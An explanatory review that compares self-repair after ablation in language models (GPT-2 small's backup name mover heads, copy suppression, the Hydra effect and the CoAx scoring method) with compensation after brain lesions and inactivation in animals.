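# Self-repair after ablation in neural networks compared with compensation after brain lesions

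## What a knockout experiment measures in a brain and in a language model

In a knockout experiment, the experimenter removes or silences one part of a system and infers the part's role from what changes. Physiologists have done this to brains since the 1820s, when Jean Pierre Flourens cut brain tissue out of living animals and studied what they could no longer do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, switch off a component of a language model while it runs and compare the output with the normal one.

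The rest of the system responds to the loss in both brains and language models, which complicates knockout experiments. After damage to one brain area, an animal may keep or regain an ability because other areas make up for the damaged one. Neuroscientists call this compensation. In a language model, later components may offset part of the effect of removing a component, immediately and without any learning. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

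In a knockout experiment, researchers remove a part, see which function fails, and attribute that function to the part. Neuropsychologists prefer a stricter form, which Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe in *Methods matter*. A lesion (permanent destruction of brain tissue, by disease or by an experimenter) to one area should impair function A but leave function B intact, and ideally a lesion elsewhere should do the reverse. This "double dissociation" rules out the explanation that A failed only because its task was harder. The inference still assumes that the rest of the brain works as it did before the lesion.

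A knockout experiment can miss a part's role if something else compensates for its loss. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each trigger saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes. A monkey that loses either structure has trouble with saccades only for a while, but the trouble persists if it loses both. An experimenter who removed one structure at a time and tested late would conclude that neither mattered. Only removing both together, a joint knockout, shows what they do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that in language models this mistake leads experimenters to underrate both the removed component and its backup, which did little in the intact model.

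The opposite mistake is to credit a part with a function it lacks because removing it disturbed something else. After surgeons removed monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex (the region just above the eyes) by suction, the monkeys struggled with reversal learning, in which an animal must relearn which object brings a reward. Researchers therefore took reversal learning to be a function of that cortex. Rudebeck and colleagues, whose work Bell and Bultitude recount, then compared suction with a toxin that kills neurons but spares the nerve fibres passing through. Monkeys with toxin lesions had no reversal deficit, but a small suction lesion aimed at the passing fibres reproduced it. The original deficit apparently came from damage to those fibres rather than from the loss of the cortex itself. The cortex does seem to matter for updating the value of food, since monkeys with either kind of lesion failed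 to devalue a food they had just eaten their fill of. Damage can also disrupt distant, intact areas by changing the input they receive, which neurologists call diaschisis.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change during a forward pass.

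The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so a head at the end of a sentence can fetch a name from its beginning. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 3,072 neurons per layer, and Meta's Llama-7B has 11,008.

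Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add their output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) the output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP. The stream at the end is therefore a plain sum: the token's initial vector, plus whatever every head and every MLP contributed along the way.

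A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. Just before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. This affects knockout experiments because all components share the divisor. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the divisor shrinks too, and every remaining contribution grows slightly even though no other component's output has changed.

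### Three ways to switch off a component

Ablation means knocking out a network component. Later layers still need an input, so the experimenter must choose a replacement for the component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

The value used to replace a head's output determines what the experiment removes. The output can be thought of as an average plus a variation that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a component's output is never near zero in normal operation, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they have received before; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to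 the model. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the chosen inputs, such as generic grammar processing, and remove what differs between them, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it also makes the result depend on which inputs the experimenter chose.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that any replacement value can do. In deletion, later layers lose information they needed. In spoofing, the inserted value carries information of its own, so the model may process the input as though it were a different one, or end up with contradictory signals unlike anything in its training. Only the effects of deletion show what the component was for. Spoofing leads to the second error of inference, in a form specific to networks, when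 the experimenter mistakes the disturbance for a lost function.

To estimate how much of the measured harm comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on a task in which it must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and measured harm by how far its predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused 11.1% of the harm caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resample ablation. By these figures, most of the harm measured with the standard methods is an artefact of the replacement. The result covers only one task in one small model. The least harmful constant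 may also cause some spoofing, so the share of harm due to deletion could be even smaller.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) pairs a true statement with a false one and uses the pair to define a scale for any value that replaces a component's output. On this scale, +1 is the component's normal output, −1 is its output on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between them. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on the scale for different prompts, so two experimenters who both report ablating a component may have removed quite different amounts of signal.

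### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Because the final residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can calculate what each component adds to the answer without removing anything. If the experimenter holds the normalisation divisor at its normal value, the step from the stream to the logits is linear, so the correct token's logit is the sum of one contribution from each component and a constant. Each component's contribution is called its direct effect.

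The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter ablates the component and lets later components respond. It includes the direct effect and all indirect effects, such as those through a later head that uses the component's output. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components. They found that it was often smaller, and named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

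Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two quantities into a measurement:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which on average adds roughly nothing to that logit, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If later parts of the model didn't react, the logit would fall by the same amount. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the model have compensated for three fifths of the loss.

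The number can also be negative. If the logit in this example had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. The logit would have fallen by more than the head's own contribution because later components worked worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. An experimenter who looked only at the fall in the logit would overestimate what the head itself adds to the answer in this case, and underestimate it when the fall was 0.2. Calling the first an overestimate is not always right, since providing input to later components may be part of the head's function.

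The formula measures the size of the offset but not its cause. Another head may have taken over, or a component that normally counteracts the ablated head may have had less to counteract. Sometimes a change in the shared divisor is enough to produce the offset. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, on nearly 99% under mean ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. For another head, in a final layer with no head or MLP after it, zero ablation could raise the logit of the right answer even though the head had been helping, so a reader of the raw result would think the head had been doing harm.

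If a head has a large direct effect but the model fully repairs its loss, it is unclear whether the head is important or irrelevant. Rushing and Nanda leave the question open, and better measurement would not obviously settle it. The answer seems to depend on whether one is asking what the head does in the intact model or if the model can do without it.

### Silencing brain tissue

An ablated component in a language model outputs exactly the value the experimenter chose, for one forward pass. No method for brains is nearly as precise. The oldest permanent method is aspiration, in which a surgeon opens the skull and removes tissue by suction under direct view. It removes large areas reliably but tends to cut the fibres underneath. For an excitotoxic lesion, the experimenter injects a toxin such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates neurons until they die but spares passing fibres. It is hard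 to know how far the toxin spread. Bell and Bultitude note that after either operation the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing. Compensation may therefore be well under way by the first measurement.

Inactivation, the temporary silencing of living tissue, shortens that delay. The most common drug is muscimol, which mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Experimenters can also cool the cortex by pumping cold fluid through a small implanted loop. Two newer methods first give neurons an extra receptor, using a virus or a transgenic animal. A drug activates the receptor in chemogenetics, and light activates it in optogenetics. This either quiets the main excitatory neurons directly or drives the inhibitory neurons that suppress them. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares the methods by timing and by how completely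 they silence the target. The table adds the timing for muscimol from Bell and Bultitude.

| Method | How long it lasts | How completely it silences |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Permanent | High, if the whole target is gone |
| Muscimol | Full effect after 10–20 minutes; wears off over a few hours, with traces up to 24 hours | Moderate |
| Cooling | Sets in within several minutes; firing takes up to an hour to recover | Moderate |
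| Chemogenetics | Minutes to hours | Low to moderate |
| Optogenetics | Milliseconds, or up to hours with special light-sensitive proteins | Low to moderate |

The fastest silencing methods leave the least time for compensation, but they also leave the most activity in the targeted area, which can be enough to support some of the behaviour. The experimenter then underestimates the area's role, even without any compensation. Silencing neighbouring tissue as well can lead the experimenter to overestimate it. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment that cooled the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring field, the dorsal zone, which studies of the primary cortex often silence by accident. The large deficits in locating sounds that researchers had attributed to the primary cortex appeared only when both areas were cooled.

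In another experiment that Slonina and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed inhibitory neurons in one layer of the cortex, and inhibitory activity in downstream layers went up. The circuit corrected the imbalance within milliseconds, so even the fastest knockout does not guarantee that researchers will measure the brain before it reacts.

### What the experimenter can see

The two fields differ most in what they can observe while a part is disabled. In a language model, an experimenter can save every activation, run the same text again with one component ablated, compare the two runs number by number, and then restore the model exactly. McGrath and colleagues did this with a model of 7 billion parameters. They calculated every layer's contribution to the logit before and after ablating a single layer, and could see which later layers had changed and by how much.

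An animal is never in quite the same state twice. It may notice the cooling or the laser light and change its strategy, and rewards on the silenced trials can teach it to work around the problem. Recordings also capture only a small sample of the brain. Until a few decades ago, researchers could record at most five neurons at once, according to *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (Bray, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). They can now record hundreds, and the newest probes have thousands of electrodes. Most studies that destroyed tissue measured only behaviour, and some that recorded neurons began after the lesion, so they had no baseline.

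Bray and colleagues built a device that destroys a small patch of cortex and keeps recording from the neurons that survive. It has an array of 96 electrodes, 4 millimetres square, and makes the lesion by passing a current through two of them. The team made fourteen lesions in two awake macaques. Although the electrodes were in place before and after each lesion, the team could not tell whether a neuron that disappeared from the recording had died or had only stopped firing.

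Neuroscientists also cannot measure a direct effect in a brain, because they cannot hold every other neuron at its normal value while measuring what one area adds to a movement or a word. They therefore cannot calculate self-repair as the difference between the total and direct effects. They can measure only the total effect on behaviour and whatever activity their electrodes record, so they have to infer compensation from an ability that returns over days or from a second knockout that does more damage than the first.

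## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while tracing how GPT-2 small selects which of two names to write. When they switched off the three attention heads that seemed to supply the name, the model still produced it. Rushing and Nanda describe this as the first discovery of self-repair. Two later papers studied the same heads, one to explain the repair and the other to build a method for finding backups.

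### The task and the heads that supply the name

The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice, so choosing the name that occurs only once solves the task. Wang and colleagues made sentences from 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

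GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output on the copy and holding all other heads at their normal values. Any change in the logit difference had to come from that head's contribution, or from MLPs that processed it on the way to the output. For heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), the logit difference dropped sharply. For heads 10.7 and 11.10 it rose, so these two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

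Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mainly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59 out of 1, meaning that they copy mostly from its position. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name. For more than 95% of names, that name was among the five highest logits in the output, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

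The name movers depend on earlier heads to pick Mary over John. Some of these earlier heads detect that the name John has occurred before, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 use that information to direct the name movers' attention away from that name. The whole circuit, the set of components that together perform the task, has 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers found one of these classes only through a knockout.

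### How the backups came to light

Every class in the circuit contained several heads, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was which. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if these three heads were doing the copying.

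They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed a little to predicting the right name in the intact model now contributed the most. The two negative heads lowered the prediction of the right name by less, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. Wang and colleagues set aside the heads that already had another role in the circuit and kept the eight others whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, naming them backup name mover heads. More generally, a backup head is one that contributes little in the intact model and much more once another head is ablated.

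The eight heads are grouped together only because they responded to the same knockout. In the intact model, four of them attend to names much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first mention of John, and one to the second. Wang and colleagues write that it was unclear to them why or how the compensation happens.

The discovery of backup heads also exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model can still do the task. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so the test cannot detect that the backups are missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added a requirement, completeness, that the circuit and the full model also respond alike to further knockouts. The smaller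 circuit easily fails this requirement because it can no longer do the task without its name movers, while the full model can.

The 26-head circuit responded much like the full model when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets of its heads or whole classes of them. When they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap between circuit and model, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out a good part of how the model responds to damage, even though it includes the backup heads.

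### Copy suppression

The negative heads explain part of the repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They call its behavior copy suppression. When an earlier component predicts a word already in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. In their standard example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because words that have already occurred in a text often occur again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

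The evidence for this comes largely from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

In the name task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream. Head 10.7, one of the negative heads, responds to that prediction by attending to Mary and lowering her logit, though too little to change the answer. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. The logit of "Mary" then recovers some of what it lost, although no head has taken over the name movers' function. This is a form of erasure, in which a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote and stops cancelling when the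 earlier one is gone.

To work out how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues measured what each later head contributed to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of all the changes:

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

The two negative heads together account for 39%. The sum is a net figure, since heads that moved in the wrong direction reduce it, and the result covers one narrow task in one small model. The paper is also inconsistent about which heads were ablated for this result. The text describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the corresponding figure mentions only those in layer 9, which would leave out head 10.0.

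Relaxation does not fully explain what Wang and colleagues saw in head 10.7. If the head had only stopped suppressing Mary, its effect would have ended up near zero, but the effect came to favour Mary. One possible reason is that the head now attends more to John and so lowers John's logit, which raises the logit difference just as raising Mary's would. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the negative heads attend to Mary rather than John mainly because of the name movers' output.

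The backup heads respond in the opposite way. When the name movers stop writing a name, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it, so something in the name movers' output must normally reduce that attention. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary", which is mainly what the name movers write. They took the change that the ablation caused in the name movers' output, removed this direction from it, and fed the rest to the later heads. Most backup heads responded much as they had to the full change, so the signal must lie elsewhere in the output, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify it. Even the negative heads depend on the "Mary" direction only in part.

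Copy suppression can also hide the importance of the suppressing heads. Head 10.7 normally weakens the prediction of a name before the residual stream reaches head 11.10, so 11.10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter ablates 10.7, the prediction is still strong when it reaches 11.10, which then suppresses it more. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore understates its normal effect.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some of a network's activations so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one. Later evidence counts against dropout as a full explanation. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in the same family. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small.

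### What a joint knockout adds

Wang and colleagues found the backups by checking which heads pushed the right name over the wrong one, which required knowing the right answer. Gong and colleagues returned to the three name movers and eight backups to develop a procedure that doesn't require the right answer, which they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx.

They first measured the repair itself, on 96 prompts from one template and with zero ablation. The margin, their term for the logit difference, was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the name movers. That drop of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, somewhat more than the 5% that Wang and colleagues found with mean ablation and 15 templates. Gong and colleagues also added up what each group of heads contributed directly to the margin:

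| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The contributions do not sum to the margin because MLPs and other parts of the model also contribute. The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, but their total effect was only 0.28. Rushing and Nanda's formula, applied to the margin, gives a self-repair of −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so the rest of the model made up for almost nine tenths of the loss.

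The heads known as backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so the known backups did only about half of the repair. The other 133 include the two negative heads, so this result fits reasonably well with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to those two, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

Gong and colleagues showed how much the model had come to depend on the backups by ablating them together with the name movers. The damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects, so ablating the heads one by one and adding up the results would miss nearly half of it.

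### The CoAx score

CoAx starts from a set S of heads that the experimenter already knows to be important, here the three name movers. For each other head u, it compares the effect of ablating u in the intact model with the effect of ablating u when S is already gone. Write z(0) for the logits of the intact model, z(u) for the logits without u, z(S) for those without S, and z(S,u) for those without either. The two effects are

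δz(u) = z(0) − z(u)

δz(u|S) = z(S) − z(S,u)

and the score is the growth from one to the other:

score(u) = E(δz(u|S)) − E(δz(u))

The function E turns a long list of logit changes into a single number. For each prompt it takes

Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

and then averages over prompts. Here v_i is the change in the logit of token i, p_i is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the changes, with likely tokens counting for more. If every logit shifts by the same amount the model's probabilities stay the same, and E is zero.

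A backup head should have a high score because ablating it has little effect at first but a large effect once S is removed. A head that is irrelevant in both conditions, or equally important in both, scores zero, so CoAx separates heads that become important after S is removed from those that already were.

Gong and colleagues prove that this second condition can be indispensable. They construct a small model in which S supplies some quantity w to the logits and a backup head b supplies it if S does not:

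z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·a_b]·w

Here q is 1 when S is present and 0 when S is ablated, and a_b is the activation of b, normally 1. A second head, n, also has activation 1 but does not appear in the equation. While S is present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of a_b, so neither ablating b nor making a small change to its activation has any effect. The same is true of n. Any score that uses only a head's activation, its gradient (the effect of such a small change) and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore be the same for both heads. When S is ablated, b supplies all of w, so ablating b as well removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

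The proof covers scores that treat each head by itself, and it assumes a completely dormant backup, whereas real backups are somewhat active in the intact model. Head 10.6, one of the eight backups, already gives the right name a weight of 0.29 in the intact model, and its contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated. Comparisons between heads can also detect the backups without ablation, because their activity tends to rise and fall with that of the name movers.

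The interaction between two heads is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Larger groups of heads have interactions of their own. With three name movers, there are seven interactions that involve a given candidate: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. A second proof shows that the difference δz(u|S) − δz(u) equals the sum of all seven, so CoAx measures them together without computing each one. In GPT-2 small, the three interactions with a single name mover contain most of the information. A version of CoAx that used only those three needed twice as many runs of the model and found the backups almost as well.

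### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and measured how highly each method placed the eight backups. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CoAx reached 0.941. The best of the standard scores computed on the intact model, a gradient method called AtP* GradDrop, reached 0.665, and ablating each head alone gave 0.603. A score that measured the heads only after the name movers were ablated reached 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from taking the difference between the intact and ablated models. A gradient method did nearly as well as CoAx, at 0.938, when Gong and colleagues took the same difference with it.

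The result barely depends on the replacement value. Recovery was 0.974 with mean ablation and 0.961 with resample ablation, both slightly better than with zero ablation. The result is also not an artefact of layer normalisation. When the shared normalisation divisor was held at its value in the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, most other heads lost theirs, and recovery rose to 0.983.

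The top of CoAx's ranking is less accurate than these figures suggest. Only four of its first eight heads, and six of its first twenty, are among the eight documented backups. Some of the other four in its first eight may be backups that fell below the arbitrary 2% threshold, so the documented list is itself uncertain. The list also favours methods similar to the one that produced it, such as ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the right name, much as Wang and colleagues did, which scores 0.971. Ranking heads by how closely their activity correlates with that of the name movers, measured in the intact model alone, scores 0.93.

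To avoid relying on the original answer key, Gong and colleagues built a second one without ablating the name movers. They picked five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of these were among the original eight. CoAx scored 0.983 at identifying the five heads, while single ablation scored 0.444, slightly worse than guessing.

They also checked that the ranking depends on which heads they removed, not just on how much they disturbed the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name movers in damage to the margin, overall change to the output, and depth in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, recovery fell to about 0.40. This control shows that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size does not reveal the backups. But removing the name movers does little damage only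 because the model repairs their loss, so the matched sets probably had much smaller direct effects and left less to repair.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads that CoAx selects are responsible for the repair. With the name movers ablated, they froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the loss. Freezing the eight documented backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing CoAx's top eight reduced it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The documented backups had gained 1.11 in direct contribution, about twice the drop caused by freezing them, presumably because other heads compensated when they were frozen.

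The response is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

### Other tasks, other models and what CoAx needs in advance

The evidence is weaker for heads other than the documented backups. Gong and colleagues also removed other classes of heads, including induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. They then froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair, and compared this with its CoAx score. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score is therefore somewhat informative about which heads will compensate, but it is a poor predictor for any particular head.

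CoAx was also tested on eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all eight, adding the heads that CoAx selected to an incomplete circuit of induction heads improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. Random heads are easy to beat, though. CoAx did better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads in five of the eight models, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

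CoAx only identifies which heads matter more after a given set is ablated, so the experimenter must choose that set correctly. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered recovery to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers in GPT-2 small, and induction heads are easy to detect in other models from how they attend to repeated random text. For an unmapped task, the experimenter would first have to find the primary heads, and self-repair makes ablating heads one at a time a poor way to find them. Path patching avoids this problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate.

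## The Hydra effect: one attention layer makes up for another

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated whole layers rather than single heads, and found a response similar to that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but in a much larger model. Wang and colleagues had suspected that training with dropout produced the backup heads, but DeepMind had trained the larger model without dropout.

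### Prompts, layers and replacements

The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its architecture and training follow those of DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. Each prompt tests factual recall by giving a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to supply the object, "baseball". McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from a dataset they call Counterfact. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a related file of true statements, Known-Facts, also has 1,209 records, so the prompts may come from that file instead.

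For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the token most likely under the intact model, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any shift that affects all tokens equally.

The researchers then ablated one attention layer, meaning all its heads at once, or one MLP. They replaced its output at the last position of the prompt with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and averaged the effects. The effect varied a lot between replacements, but on average the ablated layer's direct effect on the chosen token fell to about zero, as it should. Mean ablation would instead average the outputs first and run the model once with that average, which might not occur on any real prompt.

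For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, so ranking layers by how much damage their ablation does would give a different order from ranking them by direct effect.

### Layers 18 and 20

To find out what was offsetting the damage, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect in the intact model and again with a single layer ablated. Information flows only forwards through the layers, so ablating one can't change anything before it.

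In their main example they ablated attention layer 18, which normally raises the logit of the right answer a good deal. Attention layer 20 then raised that logit much more than it does in the intact model. The other later attention layers hardly changed.

Several late MLPs also changed. They normally lower the logit of whichever token the model favours most, but with layer 18 ablated they lowered it by less. This is erasure, as with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

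Layer 18 raises the logit of a token, but its output may also contain information that later layers use. It is unclear whether layer 20 makes up for only the lost logit or for the lost information as well. If it makes up for both, that would explain why the other attention layers hardly changed, but it is also possible that they never used layer 18's output. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these explanations would take experiments with several ablations at once. They also call these first examples largely anecdotal, so they went on to ablate every layer on every prompt.

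### Two toy models

Erasure and takeover can produce exactly the same result in a knockout experiment. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model in which an input u sets the value of a component x, and the output y is the sum of x and the response f of a later component:

y = x + f(x, u), where normally x = u

They then ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to zero. One answer is erasure:

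f = −x

The other is takeover, which McGrath and colleagues call self-repair:

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Rushing and Nanda's formula counts both as self-repair. With u = 2, the two cases look like this:

| | Intact: x + f = y | x ablated: x + f = y |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Takeover | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both rows, x has a direct effect of 2, ablating it has a total effect of zero, and f rises by 2. In the first row (erasure), the later component always cancels x, so x never influences the output. In the second row (takeover), x produces the whole output, and the later component fully replaces it after ablation. An experimenter who sees only that ablation leaves the output unchanged cannot distinguish the two cases. They can do so by checking f in the intact model, where it is negative under erasure and zero under takeover.

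Real layers cancel or replace only part of the loss, and one ablation can trigger both responses, as ablating layer 18 did.

### How much of the loss comes back

The full experiment needed one number for the response to each ablation. McGrath and colleagues define the compensatory effect of ablating attention layer k as the sum of all the changes in direct effect downstream:

CE(k) = Σ ΔDE(a(l)) for l > k, plus Σ ΔDE(m(l)) for l ≥ k

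Here a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer l, and ΔDE is a direct effect in the ablated model minus the same direct effect in the intact one. The second sum starts at layer k because a layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. When the ablated part is an MLP, both sums start at the next layer. Apart from changes in the normalisation divisor, this quantity equals self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's formula.

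Suppose an attention layer normally adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit. After that layer is ablated, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the combined contribution of the late MLPs rises from −0.8 to −0.5. The compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues calculated the direct and compensatory effects for every layer on all 1,209 prompts, and fitted a straight line through the results for each attention layer. The slope is the fraction of the ablated layer's direct effect that later layers restore. Compensation was strongest for ablations of the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the direct effect. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the ablations still did some damage, though much less than the direct effects alone would suggest.

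The line fit best at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The more layer 23 normally contributed on a prompt, the more the later layers made up for. The 92% measures how closely the prompts follow the line, not how much of the loss the later layers restored.

The relationship did not hold for the earliest and last layers. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect because later layers build on its output, but early layers have almost no direct effect on the logit, so there is little direct contribution to replace. The last layers do affect the logit directly, but few layers come after them to compensate.

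The kind of compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in attention made up a much larger part of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response predicted the total much better than the attention layers' response did, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that cancelled less. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92% to the Hydra effect, but by their own breakdown this best fit mostly reflects erasure. The 70% also combines the growth of attention layers with weaker cancelling by MLPs, so neither figure measures how well one attention layer makes up for another.

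### Dropout and "natural dropout"

DeepMind had trained the model without dropout and without stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but they have shown only that self-repair does not require dropout. They did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout, so their result doesn't measure how much it contributes to self-repair when developers use it.

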